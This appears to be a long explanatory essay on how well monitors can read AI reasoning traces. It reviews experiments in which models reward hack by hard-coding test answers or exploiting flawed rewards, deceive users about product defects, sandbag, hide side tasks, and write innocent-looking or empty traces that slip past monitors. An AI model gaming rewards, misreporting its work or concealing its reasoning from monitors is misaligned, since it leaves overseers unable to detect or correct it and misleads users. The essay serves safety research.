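The first agent in the OpenAI experiment stayed candid when its reward depended only on its results, but this does not always happen. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues trained small models on three tasks, each with a flawed reward, in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026).

In the first task, the model wrote short Python programs. It saw two of the three tests and earned its reward by passing those two, so it could write the expected answers into the program instead of solving the problem. In the second, it answered hard mathematics questions, and any negative number earned as much as the correct answer. In the third, it translated mathematical statements into Lean, a formal language that computers can check. Any valid Lean translation earned the reward, even if it didn't keep the original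 meaning, so a trivially true statement was enough.

The monitor received the question and the trace but not the answer. The table gives averages over the last 100 training steps. Monitor accuracy is the percentage of attempts that the monitor correctly classified as cheating or honest.

| Task | Training reward | Attempts that cheated | Monitor accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Task only | 95.7% | 92.5% |
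| Python | Task and monitor | 72.0% | 28.5% |
| Mathematics | Task only | 99.1% | 31.9% |
| Mathematics | Task and monitor | 96.9% | 6.4% |
| Lean | Task only | 85.1% | 16.0% |
| Lean | Task and monitor | 98.4% | 0.8% |

In mathematics, the monitor missed about two thirds of the cheating even though nobody had penalised the trace. The model wrote what looked like genuine working, with correct intermediate steps, then gave an answer that exploited the flaw. The pattern was the same on the Lean task, both for this model and for Gemma 4, a larger model from another family. When Gemma was trained on the task reward alone, the monitor's accuracy on its traces fell from 73% to 17%.

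Adding the monitor to the reward made matters worse in all three tasks. In Python, the model cheated less for roughly the first 400 of 1,500 steps and then resumed cheating, much like the agent in the OpenAI experiment. The monitor's final accuracy of 28.5% is about what it would get by never flagging anything, since 28% of the attempts involved no cheating. In Lean, pressure from the monitor was associated with more cheating at the end of training.

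The cheating rates shouldn't be taken as typical, because Anwar and colleagues first trained the Python model briefly on examples of cheating code, and the instructions for the mathematics task hinted at the flaw. Their results are better evidence of what happens to a trace once a model has found a cheat than of how often models find one.

It is less clear why Python traces stayed easy to monitor under the task reward. One possible reason is that the Python monitor counted the absence of a general solution as a sign of cheating, so it could flag a trace that contained no confession. The traces were not especially informative, averaging only 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 4 for coverage, Emmons and colleagues' measure of how fully a trace sets out the reasoning behind the final answer.

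Readability had little to do with honesty here. Average scores for how easily a person could follow the traces were at least 3.9 out of 4 on every task, even where the traces fooled the monitor. When the monitor's verdict was part of the reward, coverage rose in Python and mathematics (from 2.1 to 3.3 in mathematics), while the monitor's accuracy fell sharply. A developer who tracked only readability and coverage during training would have thought the traces were improving.

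Korbak and colleagues warned that training a model's answers could also change its reasoning trace. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (Zhou and Tao, 2026) cites evidence of this from Mitrani Hadida and colleagues (2026), who found that supervising only a model's output can lead it to obfuscate its reasoning, and that the obfuscation can carry over to other tasks.

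Training changes a model's skill as well as its incentives, which weakens comparisons of this sort. A more skilful model might write less because it needs less reasoning to reach an answer, and the monitor would then have less to read. MacDermott and colleagues (2025) controlled for accuracy to separate the two effects. According to Zhou and Tao, MacDermott's team still found that adversarial incentives made models harder to monitor, so changes in skill can't account for the whole effect.

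### Where pressure did less harm

Rewarding or penalizing the trace doesn't always have this effect. The result seems to depend largely on whether that pressure conflicts with the rest of the reward. Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) distinguish rewards on the trace that agree with the reward for the outcome, conflict with it or are unrelated to it. For instance, a reward for writing in English has little bearing on whether code passes its tests, while a penalty for mentioning a cheat conflicts with the reward that the cheat would earn.

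The conflict is weaker when honest work is rewarded reasonably well. Anwar and colleagues repeated the mathematics experiment with a different monitor, based on Llama 3.1, which at first raised false alarms on 53% of honest attempts. They rewrote its instructions to describe the flaw in the reward and require clear evidence of cheating, which cut false alarms to 13%. With this monitor in the reward, cheating stayed low in two of three training runs, and the model gave about as many correct answers as one rewarded only for correct answers. In the third run, the model cheated on nearly everything and the monitor's accuracy collapsed as before.

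Anwar and colleagues think hacks were harder to get past this monitor. Fewer false alarms may also have helped by making honest reasoning more rewarding. In the earlier example, honest work would earn about 0.35 on average with a false alarm rate of 13%, but only 0.19 with a rate of 53%. At the higher rate, a smaller share of cheats would have to go unannounced for cheating to earn more than honest work. But two runs out of three is weak evidence. With a Llama monitor on the Python task, the model ended up pairing sensible-looking traces with code that cheated.

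Evading a monitor can also make a model less accurate if the model needs its written reasoning. In a fourth experiment, Anwar and colleagues rewarded models for solving simple equations while leading the monitor to expect a wrong answer. A model with 3 billion parameters did this by leaving steps out of its trace, but it needed some of them, and its accuracy fell from almost 100% to about 60%. A model with 7 billion parameters could deceive the monitor almost completely without such a drop in accuracy. When the researchers warned the monitor to expect missing steps, the larger model took much longer to deceive it but eventually succeeded 90% of the time. The need for written reasoning therefore protected the monitor, but the protection was weaker against a model only about twice the size.

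The outcome may also depend on how far training lets a model move from its starting point, which developers often limit by subtracting a penalty for drift from the reward. Zhou and Tao describe experiments by Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) with a monitor that reads a model's internal activity. Cheating and evasion were common when the drift penalty was small, while honest behaviour appeared when both the drift penalty and the penalty for detection were large enough. Zhou and Tao used a small drift penalty themselves, so their results come from conditions that favour evasion. The findings of Taufeeque and colleagues may not hold for monitors that read reasoning traces, but they suggest that putting a monitor in the reward doesn't inevitably lead to obfuscation.

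### Misleading an observer without having a model of one

The deceptive robot arm used a formula to predict what observers would believe. The coding agent's developers gave it no such formula and wanted it to be honest, but training reinforced the attempts that passed the tests without setting off the monitor. Similarly, a moth can come to look like bark without knowing anything about birds, because birds ate the ancestors that stood out.

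The monitor can serve as the observer model that the argument's first premise requires. Training checks traces against the monitor much as the robot's planner checked paths against its formula. It rewards text that leads the monitor to conclude that the agent is honest, and the reward is the same whether that conclusion is true because the agent did honest work or false because it cheated. So the system as a whole contains an observer model, but the agent may not.

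Zhou and Tao provide some evidence that selection can work without the model having an internal picture of the monitor. They trained a model against several monitors and never gave it a monitor's score or identity as input, so it could learn about them only through the reward. In some runs, it still learned to satisfy the measurement while continuing to cheat. The network may have formed some internal picture of the monitors, since the rewards contained information about them, but the experiment gives no reason to assume that it did.

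It is also unclear how often models at this stage thought about their training. In the run with OpenAI's advanced model, Baker and colleagues used a separate monitor to look for signs that the model knew it was in training. It flagged a few hundred samples over the whole run, most of them false alarms. In a few cases, the model did suggest that an oddity in its task might exist because it was in training. The monitor's verdict wasn't part of the reward in that run, so these figures don't show what the agent had learned in the run where it was.

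The robot studies distinguished ambiguous motion from decoys, and traces vary in a similar way. A trace may leave out what the monitor needs, or it may push the monitor towards the wrong conclusion. Baker and colleagues' stricter definition of an obfuscating trace requires the second. In their example, a model recommends a man for a job although it has judged a woman better qualified. It might omit its reason or give an innocent-sounding one. The honest-looking working in the mathematics experiment is closer to a decoy. But an omission can mislead a monitor just as well, because a monitor that looks for evidence of cheating will usually clear a trace that contains none.

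What a developer can do next depends on whether the agent has its own model of the monitor. If training has only shaped a habit that happens to get past one monitor, the trace may contain no plan to deceive for the developer to find. Such a habit might also fail against a new monitor that sees different evidence, as the edited tests would have if GPT-4o could have read the agent's actions. An agent that represented its observers could adjust to the new monitor. Even a habit can work against some new monitors, though. Zhou and Tao cite two studies of monitors that read internal activity, which together found that models can learn to evade them without changing their behaviour and that the evasion can extend to monitors they never trained against.

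### How little a quiet monitor proves

In the earlier example, an honest attempt passes the monitor 90% of the time and an announced cheat passes 5% of the time. If all cheats are announced, an honest attempt is 18 times as likely to pass as a cheat, and someone who started at even odds could be about 95% confident that an attempt that passed was honest. If training then makes both kinds of attempt pass almost every time, a pass no longer changes the odds.

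Fewer alarms after training could mean that the agent has stopped cheating or that it has stopped writing about it. In the OpenAI experiment, both happened to some extent. To check whether cheating had fallen, the researchers undid the changes to the tests and ran them again. From the monitor's record alone, cheating would have seemed almost gone.

Zhou and Tao trained a model on Python problems with one visible test, and again it could cheat by writing the expected answer into its code. To detect this, two of their monitors measured how early the model settled on an answer. Each monitor cut the trace short, had the model answer from what remained, and checked whether that answer matched its eventual one. An early match suggested that the model had skipped the work. On saved examples, both monitors were moderately good at telling cheating from honest attempts.

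The researchers then used each monitor's score as a penalty and trained the model three times with each, changing only the random starting conditions between runs. In all six runs, the typical attempt ended with a suspicion score of exactly zero. The table shows how often the models were cheating at that point, with each monitor's runs ordered by cheating rate.

| Monitor | Lowest | Middle | Highest |
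|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts the trace at several points | 15.6% | 88.3% | 93.8% |
| Cuts the trace once, a quarter of the way through | 9.4% | 13.3% | 93.0% |

Where cheating persisted, the model filled the early part of its trace with generic planning and turned to the cheat only later. Average suspicion scores were no more useful than typical ones. For the monitor that cut the trace once, the run with the most cheating had the lowest average. The better runs weren't a clear success either, since the model still cheated in them and Zhou and Tao followed them for only 120 steps.

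A third monitor, which read the model's internal activity, had done slightly better than the other two on the saved examples. In those tests it read the activity at the end of the code, but during training the software took the reading later, after a short added exchange. There the monitor's score was almost zero from the first recorded step, and the model ended up cheating on at least 95% of problems in every run. The monitor had never worked at that position, so the low score wasn't a result of evasion. A developer who saw only the score couldn't have told whether the monitor was broken or the model had stopped cheating.

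Executing the programs on tests that the model had never seen did separate the runs. Zhou and Tao conclude that developers need a behavioural check separate from both the monitor and the reward. Such a check is easy to arrange for short Python problems, but Baker and colleagues warn that developers may not have one as tasks become more complex and varied.

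## What models do when they know about the monitor

The coding agents in OpenAI's experiment learned to write innocent-looking traces because the monitor's verdict affected their reward. They may have had no information about the monitor. A more direct test of the argument is to give a model facts about its observer and see whether the model uses them to mislead the observer, as the robot arm's planner used its formula.

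### Documents describing a monitor

In *Training on Documents about Monitoring Leads to CoT Obfuscation* (2026), Haskins, Chughtai and Engels supplied these facts through training documents. They first trained each model on documents that taught it to hide known product defects from users, then made two versions of it. They trained the control on further documents about this behaviour, and the monitor-aware version on documents about a monitor that checks reasoning traces for signs of it and whose alarms lead to the model being shut down. They used the same number of documents for both versions and no example traces, so neither version was shown how to write a trace that would get past a monitor.

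The researchers did this with eight models, and in every one the monitor-aware version deceived users without detection more often than the control. The table shows the results for gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download.

| Outcome | Control | Monitor-aware version |
|---|---|---|
| Deceived the user, and the monitor noticed | 44.7% | 12.0% |
| Deceived the user, and the monitor missed it | 1.7% | 25.7% |
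| Missed deceptions, counting only cases with a defect | 3.1% | 50.9% |

The first two rows give percentages of all responses, including those about products with no defect, where the model had nothing to hide. The last row covers only responses about defective products. Those made up about half of the total, so the figures in the last row are about twice as high as the ones above.

Overall, the control deceived users in 46.4% of its responses, and the monitor caught 96% of those deceptions. The monitor-aware version deceived users in 37.7% of its responses, but the monitor caught only 32% of those deceptions. Learning about the monitor may have discouraged some deception, but the larger change was in what the model wrote.

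The control was given extra documents about hiding defects, which may have made it more likely to deceive users or to discuss defects in its trace. Those documents could account for some of the gap, but they seem unlikely to explain a fall from 96% to 32%.

### Hiding a defect or avoiding the subject

To test whether the monitor-aware model had simply stopped reasoning about defects, Haskins and colleagues switched off reasoning in both that model and the control. The control then deceived users 10.5% of the time and the monitor-aware model 16.6%. With reasoning on, the monitor-aware model's undetected deceptions alone came to 25.7%. Writing a trace therefore seems to have helped it deceive, even when the trace contained nothing for the monitor to flag.

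The researchers also had a language model judge whether each trace could plausibly have come from a case with no defect. It ruled this out for 93.8% of the control's traces but only 38.4% of the monitor-aware version's. The monitor-aware version often wrote in general terms about what information to share with the user instead of discussing the defect. Such a trace is closer to the robot's ambiguous motion than to a decoy, because it would also fit a product with no defect.

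It is less clear whether the model was reasoning about what the monitor would believe. Haskins and colleagues accept that it may have learned a simpler habit, "concept-avoidance", in which it keeps away from topics that the documents linked with alarms and shutdown. People can similarly learn to avoid a word without considering who might be listening.

A reader commenting on Haskins and colleagues' online account of the work suggested another explanation. The model already had a rule against confirming internal information to outsiders. Once it learned that someone else reads its trace, it may have applied the rule there too, without intending to deceive the monitor. The reader also pointed out that the model might have stopped using what it knew about the defect, in which case it should do worse on tasks that require that knowledge. The published results don't distinguish between these possibilities.

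The explanation makes little immediate difference to a developer whose monitor has just missed a deception. It matters more for the argument's first premise, which concerns agents that model their observers, and for how well the concealment would work against a different monitor.

Haskins and colleagues say their results show that this can happen, not that it is likely in today's models. Their documents gave the models a much higher concentration of facts about monitoring than ordinary training text would, and their monitor was probably simpler than the best ones in use. In a further experiment, a monitor penalised gpt-oss-120b during training on coding problems. Versions that had read about the monitor learned to cheat undetected about 40% faster than the controls.

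### Reasoning that a model has to write down

A trace can reveal misbehaviour for two reasons, which Korbak and colleagues call necessity and propensity. On some tasks, a model has to write out its reasoning to succeed. On others, it doesn't have to but tends to anyway.

A model's reasoning trace can refer to a hint that its final answer leaves out. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) gave 12 models multiple-choice questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's supposed opinion or a leaked answer key. When gpt-oss-120b chose the wrong answer that the hint pointed to, its trace contained words related to the hint 93.0% of the time, but its final answer never did. Across all 12 models, 11.8% of such cases had no mention of the hint in either the trace or the answer.

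Young's figures are approximate because he searched for keywords, which can appear without any admission of influence, and counted every answer that matched a misleading hint, even though the model might have chosen some of them anyway. Still, gpt-oss-120b, which is usually open about what influences its answers, had a much lower detection rate in the defect experiment after training on documents about a monitor. This may be because a model can leave a fault out of its answer without writing down that the product is faulty.

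Reasoning that a model needs in order to reach its result should be harder to hide. Suppose a model solves 80% of a set of hard problems when it writes out its reasoning and 20% when it doesn't. If it leaves out its reasoning to hide it, it will fail on most of the problems. It could try to disguise the reasoning instead, but the disguised text would still have to help it solve the problems.

Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested whether models could manage such a disguise. The models had to solve difficult science questions while making their reasoning look as if it concerned a different science, such as chemistry for a physics problem. Another model had refined the instructions over many attempts to make the disguise as effective as possible. Two of Google's Gemini models could not evade the monitors without a significant loss of accuracy. METR (2025), an organisation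 that evaluates AI models, described the experiment and repeated it with other models.

METR found the same with two Claude models and GPT-4o. METR used 152 problems on which one of the Claude models did much better when it wrote out its reasoning. GPT-4o-mini, though weaker than the models it was monitoring, scored 0.82 at telling disguised traces from ordinary ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A stronger monitor, o3, scored 0.94.

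The monitors had an advantage because they knew which science the models were trying to hide. The task was also artificial, since few people have any reason to pass off physics as chemistry. But the result doesn't depend on the models being candid by default, because they were told to hide their reasoning and got more answers wrong when they tried.

The defect study supports the same conclusion. Haskins and colleagues also gave their models a harder task, in which deceiving the user meant building a complete command to steal login credentials. On steps where gpt-oss-120b was carrying out the theft, training on documents about the monitor reduced detection by only 7.4%. On other steps, where mentioning the theft served no purpose, it reduced detection by 22.5%. The model learned to leave out unnecessary mentions of the theft but was much less successful at hiding the reasoning that produced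 the command.

However, a trace does not always reveal more when the model needs it more to reach the answer. In a later comment, Haskins reported that the researchers had also tried versions of the defect task in which the answer depended more on the trace, and that hiding the defect was no harder for the model. Haskins expects the effect to vary considerably between tasks.

Bürger and colleagues suggest, as a possible explanation, that a model may need its trace for one part of a task but not for the part a monitor is meant to check. In their medical example, a model might have to write out its conversion of laboratory values into familiar units before it can make a diagnosis. It could then take the patient's age into account in a single internal step, without writing anything about it. The trace would be necessary for the diagnosis but would not show whether or how age influenced it.

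Age could also influence the written steps, for example by making the model slightly more likely to consider one disease than another. The model would then need the trace to produce this effect, but it might still never mention age. Bürger and colleagues found monitoring failures in both situations. In their hard diagnostic task, the traces hardly ever mentioned a clinical attribute that influenced at least 24% of the correct answers.

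They expect monitoring to become reliable when the model has to spend many consecutive steps mainly on the thing being monitored. They think the disguised science problems were very probably of this kind, because the model had to work through the subject it was trying to hide. Stealing credentials comes closer to this than hiding a defect does. Even then, a model might do the necessary work in words that appear to be about something else.

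The need to write out reasoning therefore offers more protection when the harmful part of a task requires more reasoning. Korbak and colleagues think that many of the most severe risks, such as sabotage or a model copying itself to another computer, require planning and therefore written reasoning. They call this an open question, and point out that as people trust AI systems with more high-stakes work, some dangerous actions will need hardly any reasoning. For example, a model that manages a company's payments could do serious damage with one transfer.

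As models improve, they can also do more without written reasoning. Gould and colleagues (2026) estimate that the length of the tasks leading models can complete without it has roughly doubled each year. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) found that models trained on swapped traces lost their accuracy only on large school mathematics problems, which suggests that smaller problems did not require a valid trace.

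### Whether models can control their traces

A model may be unable to leave a revealing sentence out of its reasoning, even when it doesn't need the sentence to do the task. Controllability is a model's ability to shape its reasoning trace on demand while still doing the task. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported tests of this ability in 13 models. The researchers created more than 13,000 tasks, each combining a question from an existing test with an instruction about the trace, such as to write only in lowercase, avoid certain words or end each sentence with a given word.

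Depending on the model, between 0.1% and 15.4% of traces followed the instruction. The models usually understood the instruction, and they often remarked in the trace that they were breaking it but continued to do so.

Larger models had somewhat more control over their reasoning traces, but control fell as models reasoned for longer. It also fell during reinforcement learning, and one small model's score dropped by more than a factor of ten when it was trained on mathematics. Telling models that someone was monitoring their traces raised their scores only slightly. OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to pose a major risk to monitoring at the time, though training pressure on the traces, among other things, could still make them less informative.

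*Noticing the Watcher* reports a similar gap between knowing about a monitor and being able to evade it. The study gave agents a main task and a concealed side task and told them that their reasoning was private, but a hidden monitor read the traces and stopped the agent whenever it found something suspicious. In up to 19% of episodes, the most capable models became confident from these interruptions alone that a monitor existed. In rare cases, a model decided to keep the side task out of its reasoning, but every model that did so discussed the side task openly in the next episode.

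These failures are reassuring, but following an instruction to write in lowercase is only a stand-in for hiding a plan. OpenAI acknowledges that the ideal test would use models with misaligned goals of their own, and that such models might be able to do more or less than the scores indicate.

These compliance scores may understate how well models can control their written reasoning. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis, 2026) reports that two of the models studied began almost every trace with "Okay". If told to write in capitals, a model that always opens this way fails at the first word and tends to carry on in the same style. Preventing the usual openings raised average compliance from about 8% to 25% in one model and from about 3% to 23% in the other, so part of the low score reflected a fixed way of starting. A model with something to hide would not need to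 change its opening, because it could leave out a sentence later in the trace.

Van Deventer and colleagues also found that leaving things out seems to be a different ability from adding words or changing style. Across 12 models, those that were better at one tended to be slightly worse at the other. A model must leave things out to keep a defect out of its trace, so an average over all types of instruction could hide a change in the ability that matters most.

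Controllability can also change quickly. Nishimura-Gasparian and Parikh (2026) trained each of four models on just 240 examples of reasoning that followed instructions. On OpenAI's test, which used a largely different set of instructions, the average score rose from 2.9% to 8.8%. They think so little training is unlikely to have taught the models a new skill, so the ability was probably there already. They also think developers are unlikely to train for this on purpose, but that ordinary training might bring it out by accident. They note that scores had risen from 2.6% for GPT-5 to 15.4% for GPT-5.2, and OpenAI apparently wasn't sure why.

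### From control to concealment

None of these tests shows that a model with more control over its trace would hide more from a monitor. But among the eight models that Haskins and colleagues tested, those better at following instructions about their trace tended to have larger drops in detection rate after reading about the monitor. The correlation was 0.80, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. It rose to 0.90 when the researchers counted only instructions that required a model to reorganise its reasoning, leaving out those about capital letters and similar details.

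For a correlation of 0.80 among only eight models, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.96, so the true correlation could be much weaker. More capable models might also be better at both things for some other reason. Van Deventer and colleagues found no consistent relationship between controllability and monitorability in their 12 models, and in some tests the models that were better at adding words or changing style were easier to monitor. But those models had no particular reason to hide anything, whereas the eight models in the defect study had learned that detection would lead to shutdown.

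An experiment that changes how much control a model has over its trace can separate these influences better than a correlation can. Yong, Arnav and colleagues ran one in *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (November 2026). They trained gpt-oss-20b, a smaller relative of the model in the defect study, on mathematical reasoning rewritten in the voices of many characters. The training contained no misbehaviour, monitor or examples of hiding anything. The model still became better at following other kinds of instruction about its trace, such as avoiding certain words.

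The researchers then gave the model a main task and a side task. The monitor saw the main task and the trace, and had to work out whether the model was also doing something else. The monitor's g-mean squared, which multiplies the share of real cases caught by the share of innocent cases cleared, was 0.94 for the original model. For the retrained model, it was 0.68 without any instruction to hide the side task and 0.22 when the researchers told the model to hide it.

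These scores give a rough measure of how strongly the absence of an alarm suggests that a run had no side task. The researchers set the monitor to raise a false alarm on about 5% of runs without a side task. At that rate, it would have caught about 99% of the original model's side tasks, 72% of the retrained model's and 23% when the retrained model was trying to hide them. For the original model, a run without a side task was dozens of times more likely to pass without an alarm than a run that had a side task. For the retrained model, it was about 3 times more likely, and only about 1.2 times when the model had been instructed to hide its side tasks.

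The drop to 0.68 may mean only that the retrained model lost some of its habit of writing about everything it did, rather than that it was being secretive. The side task was a second job the researchers had given it, and it had no evident reason to conceal the work. Its traces were also shorter, but it revealed less than the original model even in traces of similar length. Yong and colleagues do not know why learning to write in different voices had this effect.

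Monitoring still held up somewhat better when the model needed to write out its reasoning. On physics side tasks that the retrained model could solve without written reasoning, its score was 0.16 below the original model's, compared with 0.07 below on tasks it could not solve that way. The researchers also retrained a larger model, Kimi-K2.6, and tested it as an agent on multi-step jobs. It was harder to monitor on short ones, but on longer ones the monitor caught nearly all of its side tasks unless the model was told to hide them.

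The retrained model could use its control to reveal more as well as less. When the researchers asked it to state any hidden objective or outside influence in its trace, its score returned to about the original model's level on one test and exceeded that level on another. A developer could make the same request of any model, but Yong and colleagues do not claim that it would work on a model that was trying to evade its monitor.

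When the researchers told the original model to hide the side task, its score changed relatively little. It knew exactly what to conceal but could not keep the task out of its trace. The argument's third premise, that an agent able to produce true beliefs can also produce false ones, does not account for this difficulty. The robot arm's planner only had to find a misleading path, because the motors would follow any path it chose. A language model can know what its monitor is looking for and still write it down, so to mislead the monitor deliberately, it also needs control over its trace.

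A model may not need much control over its trace to hide a side task. On OpenAI's test, Yong and colleagues' retrained model followed only about 23% of the instructions about its trace, not far above the 15.4% that the best model had scored in March. Yet it hid most of its side tasks when asked. A developer who saw only the test score might reasonably conclude that the model could hide very little.

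## Frontier models in 2026 and the decline of readable reasoning

Most of the models in these experiments are stand-ins for the systems people use. During 2026, frontier models, the most capable of those systems, also became harder to monitor through their reasoning traces. Some of the difficulty involves models steering what they write, but much of it seems to come from models being able to do more without writing anything.

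### The evidence at the end of 2025

In December 2025, OpenAI published *Monitoring Monitorability*, in which Guan, Wang and colleagues used three kinds of test to track how well monitors can read the company's models. In an intervention test, the researchers change something about the task, and the monitor has to tell whether the change affected the model's answer. For example, they told a model that showing advanced knowledge of cybersecurity would prevent its release, and the monitor had to spot whether the model then gave wrong answers on purpose. A process test uses a problem with only a few possible solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires one of a handful of theorems, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took. In an outcome-property test, the researchers can check some fact about the result for themselves. For example, if a coding task is impossible and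 the model's code still passes every test, the model must have subverted the tests, and the monitor has to notice this.

*Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), OpenAI's summary of the work, describes a suite of 13 evaluations in 24 settings. The researchers scored monitors by g-mean squared, where random guessing scores 0.25. Monitors generally did better with longer reasoning traces, and a monitor that saw only the trace did much better than one that saw only actions and answers. Scores were generally low when monitors had only actions or a short trace.

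At the time, this seemed manageable, because developers choose how long a model reasons. Guan and colleagues also found that a developer could often replace a large model reasoning briefly with a smaller one reasoning for longer. The smaller model was much easier to monitor and almost as capable, but cost more to run. They called this extra cost a monitorability tax, a term Baker and colleagues had used for a different sacrifice. The models they compared differed about a hundredfold in the computation used for initial training. They trained each size only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

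They could also learn more from a model by questioning it afterwards, for instance about whether it had used a hint. The model's reasoning before it replied helped the monitor more than the reply itself.

Reinforcement learning did not clearly reduce monitorability, although there were reasons to expect it might, such as length limits that reward models for writing less. In two of OpenAI's large training runs, monitorability rose early on and then changed little. OpenAI warned that this was only two runs and that much larger ones might still reduce it. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the team's release of most of the datasets in April 2026, which made it easier for others to repeat the tests.

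### A forecast from the AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the British government, was less optimistic about the future. In *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026), Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues examined five sources of information about a model, including its reasoning trace. They drew on interviews with 25 experts from AI developers, government, universities and non-profit organisations, and concluded that the foundations of current oversight were likely to erode without effective intervention.

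This was a forecast. In a personal comment on the report, Taylor, the lead author, described existing oversight as "pretty decent" and wrote that people could usually catch a model that deliberately did something bad. He suspected, though, that this was still relatively easy and would get harder as models became more capable.

### What OpenAI reported about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, along with a document on its safety testing, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The system card reports that Astra was substantially harder to monitor through its trace than earlier models, mostly because it wrote so little. Its traces were shorter than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and more often empty or nearly empty. On several tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer traces of similar length.

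In one test, a patient's opinion influenced Astra's answers to health questions, but its reasoning trace gave what looked like an independent reason. In another, on impossible coding tasks, Astra's shorter traces tended to describe a workaround as ordinary tidying of the code, while Sol's more often described it openly as a way around a restriction. OpenAI did not consider Astra's wording proof of deliberate obfuscation.

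Monitors that saw only actions did better with Astra than with Sol. This was partly good news, because Astra's final answers more often mentioned what had influenced them. But in one test, both models secretly passed on confidential figures when told to, and Astra scored better only because it hid them less skilfully. Overall, a monitor with access to everything still did worse with Astra than with Sol.

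OpenAI also tested what Astra could do if it tried to avoid a monitor, and gave AISI access to run some of its own tests. The table shows the largest differences. AISI provided the mathematics result and the overall figures for following instructions.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Followed an instruction about the trace, in traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens | 60.9% | 16.1% |
| Followed an instruction about the trace, overall | 93% | 48% |
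| Hardest mathematics solved half the time with no written working, by the time people need | 30.9 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| Deliberate wrong answers that a monitor caught from the trace, after an instruction to evade it | Under 11% | Nearly 100% |

The last row is about sandbagging, which means doing badly on purpose. OpenAI had both models sandbag on multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects, and their accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. A deliberate wrong answer looks like an honest mistake, so seeing everything the model did could not make up for the lack of a candid trace. Part of OpenAI's monitoring system, with access to the whole record, caught almost none of either model's sandbagging on these questions. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra sandbagging covertly.

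Other kinds of misbehaviour were easier to catch. When OpenAI told Astra to sabotage company systems while doing an ordinary coding job, Astra often got past a monitor that read only its trace, but almost never past a sensitive monitor that also saw its actions. In another test, Astra had to solve a mathematics problem secretly while writing software. OpenAI chose problems that Astra needed between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve, and a monitor that saw everything always noticed. Astra could therefore do without some reasoning, but the tests showed no sign that it could disguise reasoning it needed. The experiments by METR and Google DeepMind with disguised science problems had suggested the same.

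### Disputed explanations

OpenAI was still investigating why Astra had so much more control over its traces. It was fairly confident that it had not put significant direct pressure on the traces by grading them during training, and quite confident that changes in the model's design had not caused the increase. Astra's control did increase along with what it could do without writing out its reasoning.

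Critics suspected the design. Shortly before the release, a news report described a technique that could make less of the reasoning in OpenAI's models visible, and Marcus (2026), in *Red Alert*, objected that it might make monitoring difficult or impossible. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, refers to reports that Astra is a looped transformer. An ordinary transformer must write down a long chain of reasoning to carry it out. A looped transformer passes information through some of its layers more than once before it writes the next token, so it can take more steps in a row without writing any of them down.

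OpenAI's statement about the design covers only Astra's control over its trace. A looped design could leave that control unchanged and still let the model do more reasoning without writing it down. Tomek Korbak, who led the 2025 position paper on monitorability and was then a researcher at OpenAI, made the broader claim that the overall drop in monitorability was due to greater intelligence, not to the design or to direct pressure on traces.

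The size of the change gives some support to the critics. Gould and colleagues had estimated that the length of tasks leading models could do without written reasoning doubled about once a year. The rise from 3.6 to 30.9 minutes between one model and its successor is an 8.6-fold increase, or about three doublings. But the two estimates may not measure quite the same thing, and AISI warned that Astra might have seen some of the mathematics problems during training, which would inflate its result.

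The dispute was also about disclosure. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) points out that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had co-written the 2025 position paper, which asked developers to report changes of this kind. OpenAI reported this change in considerable detail, but outsiders still cannot check its explanation without knowing how the company built and trained the model.

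### When developers reward traces by accident

A developer may grade reasoning traces during training despite intending not to. OpenAI has disclosed that it accidentally did so in some of the reinforcement learning runs for several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and some of OpenAI's faster and smaller models, but not GPT-5.5. It found no clear fall in monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

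An outside researcher reviewed this evidence in Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* and concluded that OpenAI's investigation removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident raised about releasing the models. Anthropic also trained on reasoning text by accident, which may help explain why its Claude models had more control over their reasoning traces than OpenAI's models did before Astra.

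These accidents put much weaker pressure on the trace than the monitor did in Baker and colleagues' coding experiment. A grader that happens to see the trace while judging something else may rarely penalise an admission of cheating. But a developer that has made this mistake without noticing has less reason to be sure that it didn't repeat the mistake when training a later model.

### OpenAI's study of November 2026

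OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, published on 10 November 2026, examines the causes more broadly. It covers two abilities that affect monitoring: how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning, and how well it can control the reasoning it writes. The researchers call both imperfect proxies for monitorability, because a model may have either ability and never use it against a monitor.

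The first ability improved as a model's perplexity fell. Perplexity is a measure of how well a model predicts text after its initial training, before reinforcement learning. If p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, then:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, or 3 if the probability were one third. Developers work hard to lower perplexity because better prediction tends to make models more capable in general.

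Better prediction could reduce the need for a trace. People often write down a conclusion without the steps that led to it, so to predict the conclusion well, a model has to work out at least some of those steps internally before it produces the next token. Some changes in model design also improved reasoning without a trace, as Astra's critics would have expected.

Reinforcement learning and training on text generated by other models could both increase a model's control over its trace. OpenAI found in March 2026 that control fell during reinforcement learning, but the November finding is only that reinforcement learning can raise control, so the two don't necessarily conflict. OpenAI had already described Astra as unlike its previous models in this respect.

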